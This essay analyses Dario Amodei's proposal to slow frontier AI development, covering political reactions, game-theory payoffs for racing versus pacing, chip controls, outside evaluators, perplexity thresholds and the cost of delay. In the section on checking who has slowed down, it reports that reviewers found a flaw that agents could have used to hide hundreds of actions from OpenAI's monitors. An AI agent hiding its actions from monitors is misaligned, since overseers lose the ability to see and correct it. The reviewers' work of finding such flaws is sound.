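Before Amodei published his September essay, Altman had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). After the essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. President Trump did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported Trump's promise that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

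China's *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. To Beijing, this must look like a request to help preserve America's lead. Even so, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so they are willing to discuss at least some of the danger.

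Some people in the industry fear regulators more than AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, told his followers that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also argued that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules to suit themselves. Legislators should take both dangers seriously. But without a regulator, those same few companies alone decide when to train and release their models, so Le Pogam needs to explain who else would restrain them.

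Others suspect a sales pitch. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock-market flotation in history, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. But postponing its next product just after selling shares would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to impress investors.

Critics on the other side want to go much further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by promoting the superintelligence ban he and Bernie Sanders had proposed. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered.

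Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if China stopped too, but the other two would remain, and neither depends on AI being inevitable. If Amodei would still oppose a worldwide pause, he should say that he wants powerful AI built, and then readers can judge his evidence that it will be safe. Zvi says he can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes it will be safe.

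### Two kinds of race

How much a cautious company can achieve depends on what its rivals do and on what it thinks they will do. The two tables here illustrate this with invented numbers. They show the choosing company's payoff, counting everything it cares about, including safety.

| First illustration | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| I pace | 4 | 0 |
| I race | 3 | 2 |

Let *x* be the chance that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*x* on average and racing is worth 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*. Pacing is therefore better only if

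4*x* > 2 + *x*, which means *x* > 2/3

Suppose each company thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to pace. Pacing then has an expected value of 2.4 for each company and racing 2.6, so both race. They get 2 each, and each concludes that it was right to doubt the other. If they had put the chance at 70 per cent, pacing would have been worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both would have paced and got 4 each. The technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases, so a belief that nobody can stop the race is enough to cause it.

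More rivals make agreement harder. If a company has three rivals that decide independently, and any one of them racing would spoil the result, each must be at least 87 per cent likely to pace for the chance that all three do to reach about two-thirds (0.87³).

Promises help less than we might hope. In this game, a company that secretly plans to race still gets more if its rival paces (3 instead of 2), so it would promise to pace even if it didn't mean to. The friendly statements of September are weak evidence for the same reason. An inspector who could tell each company what the other is doing would be more useful. Raising the payoff for pacing alone would also help. If the 0 in the table were a 1, pacing would be better whenever *x* was above one-half.

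In the second illustration, racing alone is more tempting:

| Second illustration | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| I pace | 3 | 0 |
| I race | 4 | 1 |

Racing is now worth 1 more than pacing, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had paced. More trust makes no difference, because a company certain that its rival would pace would still do better by racing.

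Only enforcement can change this. If an inspector catches a share *d* of violations and the penalty is *f*, racing stops being worthwhile when *df* is greater than 1. If the inspector catches half of them, the penalty must be above 2. Companies that expect to compete for years can also punish each other. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 at first but loses 2 in each later round if its rival responds by racing. This threat doesn't work if the first round decides everything, as "whoever wins AI wins" implies.

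It is hard to know which illustration is closer to reality. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Someone in either kind of race could say either of these things. A voluntary agreement, such as the accord that Trump and the leading AI companies signed in September, could work in the first kind of race if the companies could check on one another, but in the second kind they would all have a reason to cheat.

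In both illustrations, a company that expects its rivals to race should never pause, yet OpenAI and Anthropic did. The illustrations may overstate how much a company loses from a short pause, and they omit its own reasons to avoid releasing a system that attacks strangers. But such selfish reasons may stop being enough to justify a pause long before it has lasted a year.

### Chips and lagging rivals

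A long American slowdown would also depend on how far behind the Chinese companies are. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more", while Amodei thinks the Americans are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Neither figure is exact, because a model can be close on one test and far behind on another.

Brookings says Chinese laboratories are short of computing power because they have less money and because the United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic also attributes the American lead in computing partly to these controls, though it competes with Chinese companies and wants the controls to continue. It's difficult to say how much of the gap the controls explain. But American governments have tightened them several times since 2022 to hold China back, which would be pointless if they believed nobody could change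 when a country gets powerful AI.

We can work out roughly how long a slowdown the lead allows. Let *L* be the lead in months, *D* the length of an American pause, and *s* the followers' speed during it, as a share of the leaders' usual speed. The lead that remains is

*L* − *sD*

If the American lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and the pause lasts 12 months, followers moving at full speed (*s* = 1) end up three months ahead, while followers moving at half speed are still three months behind. Chip controls reduce *s*, and so does the pause itself if Chinese companies rely on copying new American models. For the Americans to keep any lead after a two-year pause, *s* would have to be below 0.375. So the longer delay that Amodei mentions probably requires either China's cooperation or much more effective controls.

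A pause also does not affect models that people can already download, such as GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Nobody can recall every copy of such a model.

### Checking who has slowed down

Amodei's first step is to place outside evaluators in the companies, with access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If Anthropic used a new model for forbidden research ten days after training it, nobody could see this from outside the data centre, but an evaluator who can read the company's records might notice.

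Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this, and Anthropic has begun working with METR. But Zvi says the evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Inspectors can evidently find flaws that a company has missed, but they also need enough time and access to check the fixes.

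Regulators also need a way to decide when a model is capable enough to require new safeguards. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at point *i*, its perplexity over *N* words is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Companies would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text secret so that no model could memorise it. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model will obey instructions, so OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. At the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly check whether people can still monitor the model.

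Verification between countries will be harder. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking their government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. The two countries could start this work before deciding whether to slow down, and it would make any later promise to do so more believable.

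### What a delay costs

Amodei has a personal reason to fear delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to many preventable deaths.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths from the year it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 20 million lives. If the catastrophe that people fear would kill everyone, the delay saves more lives than it costs as long as it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than

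20 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

Even if AI would prevent every death, the figure is only 0.73 points. It is much higher for a less extreme disaster. If the worst AI could plausibly do is kill 1 per cent of humanity, a year's delay has to reduce the chance of that by more than 24 points, which is a lot to expect. Disagreements about pacing are therefore partly about how bad the worst outcomes could be, as well as how likely they are.

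This calculation leaves out people who are not yet born, and everything AI might do besides saving or ending lives. It also assumes that a delay makes AI safer, but a company might waste the time, or a more reckless rival might take the lead. Cures might also arrive much more slowly than Amodei hopes, because doctors would still have to test them on patients, so a delay in AI might cause fewer deaths than estimated.

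The effect on patients also depends on the kind of delay. Anthropic's 14-day rule stops a new model from helping to design more capable ones, but its own scientists could still use the model to look for drugs. The pause on general releases could harm patients more, since it keeps new models from biologists who work elsewhere.
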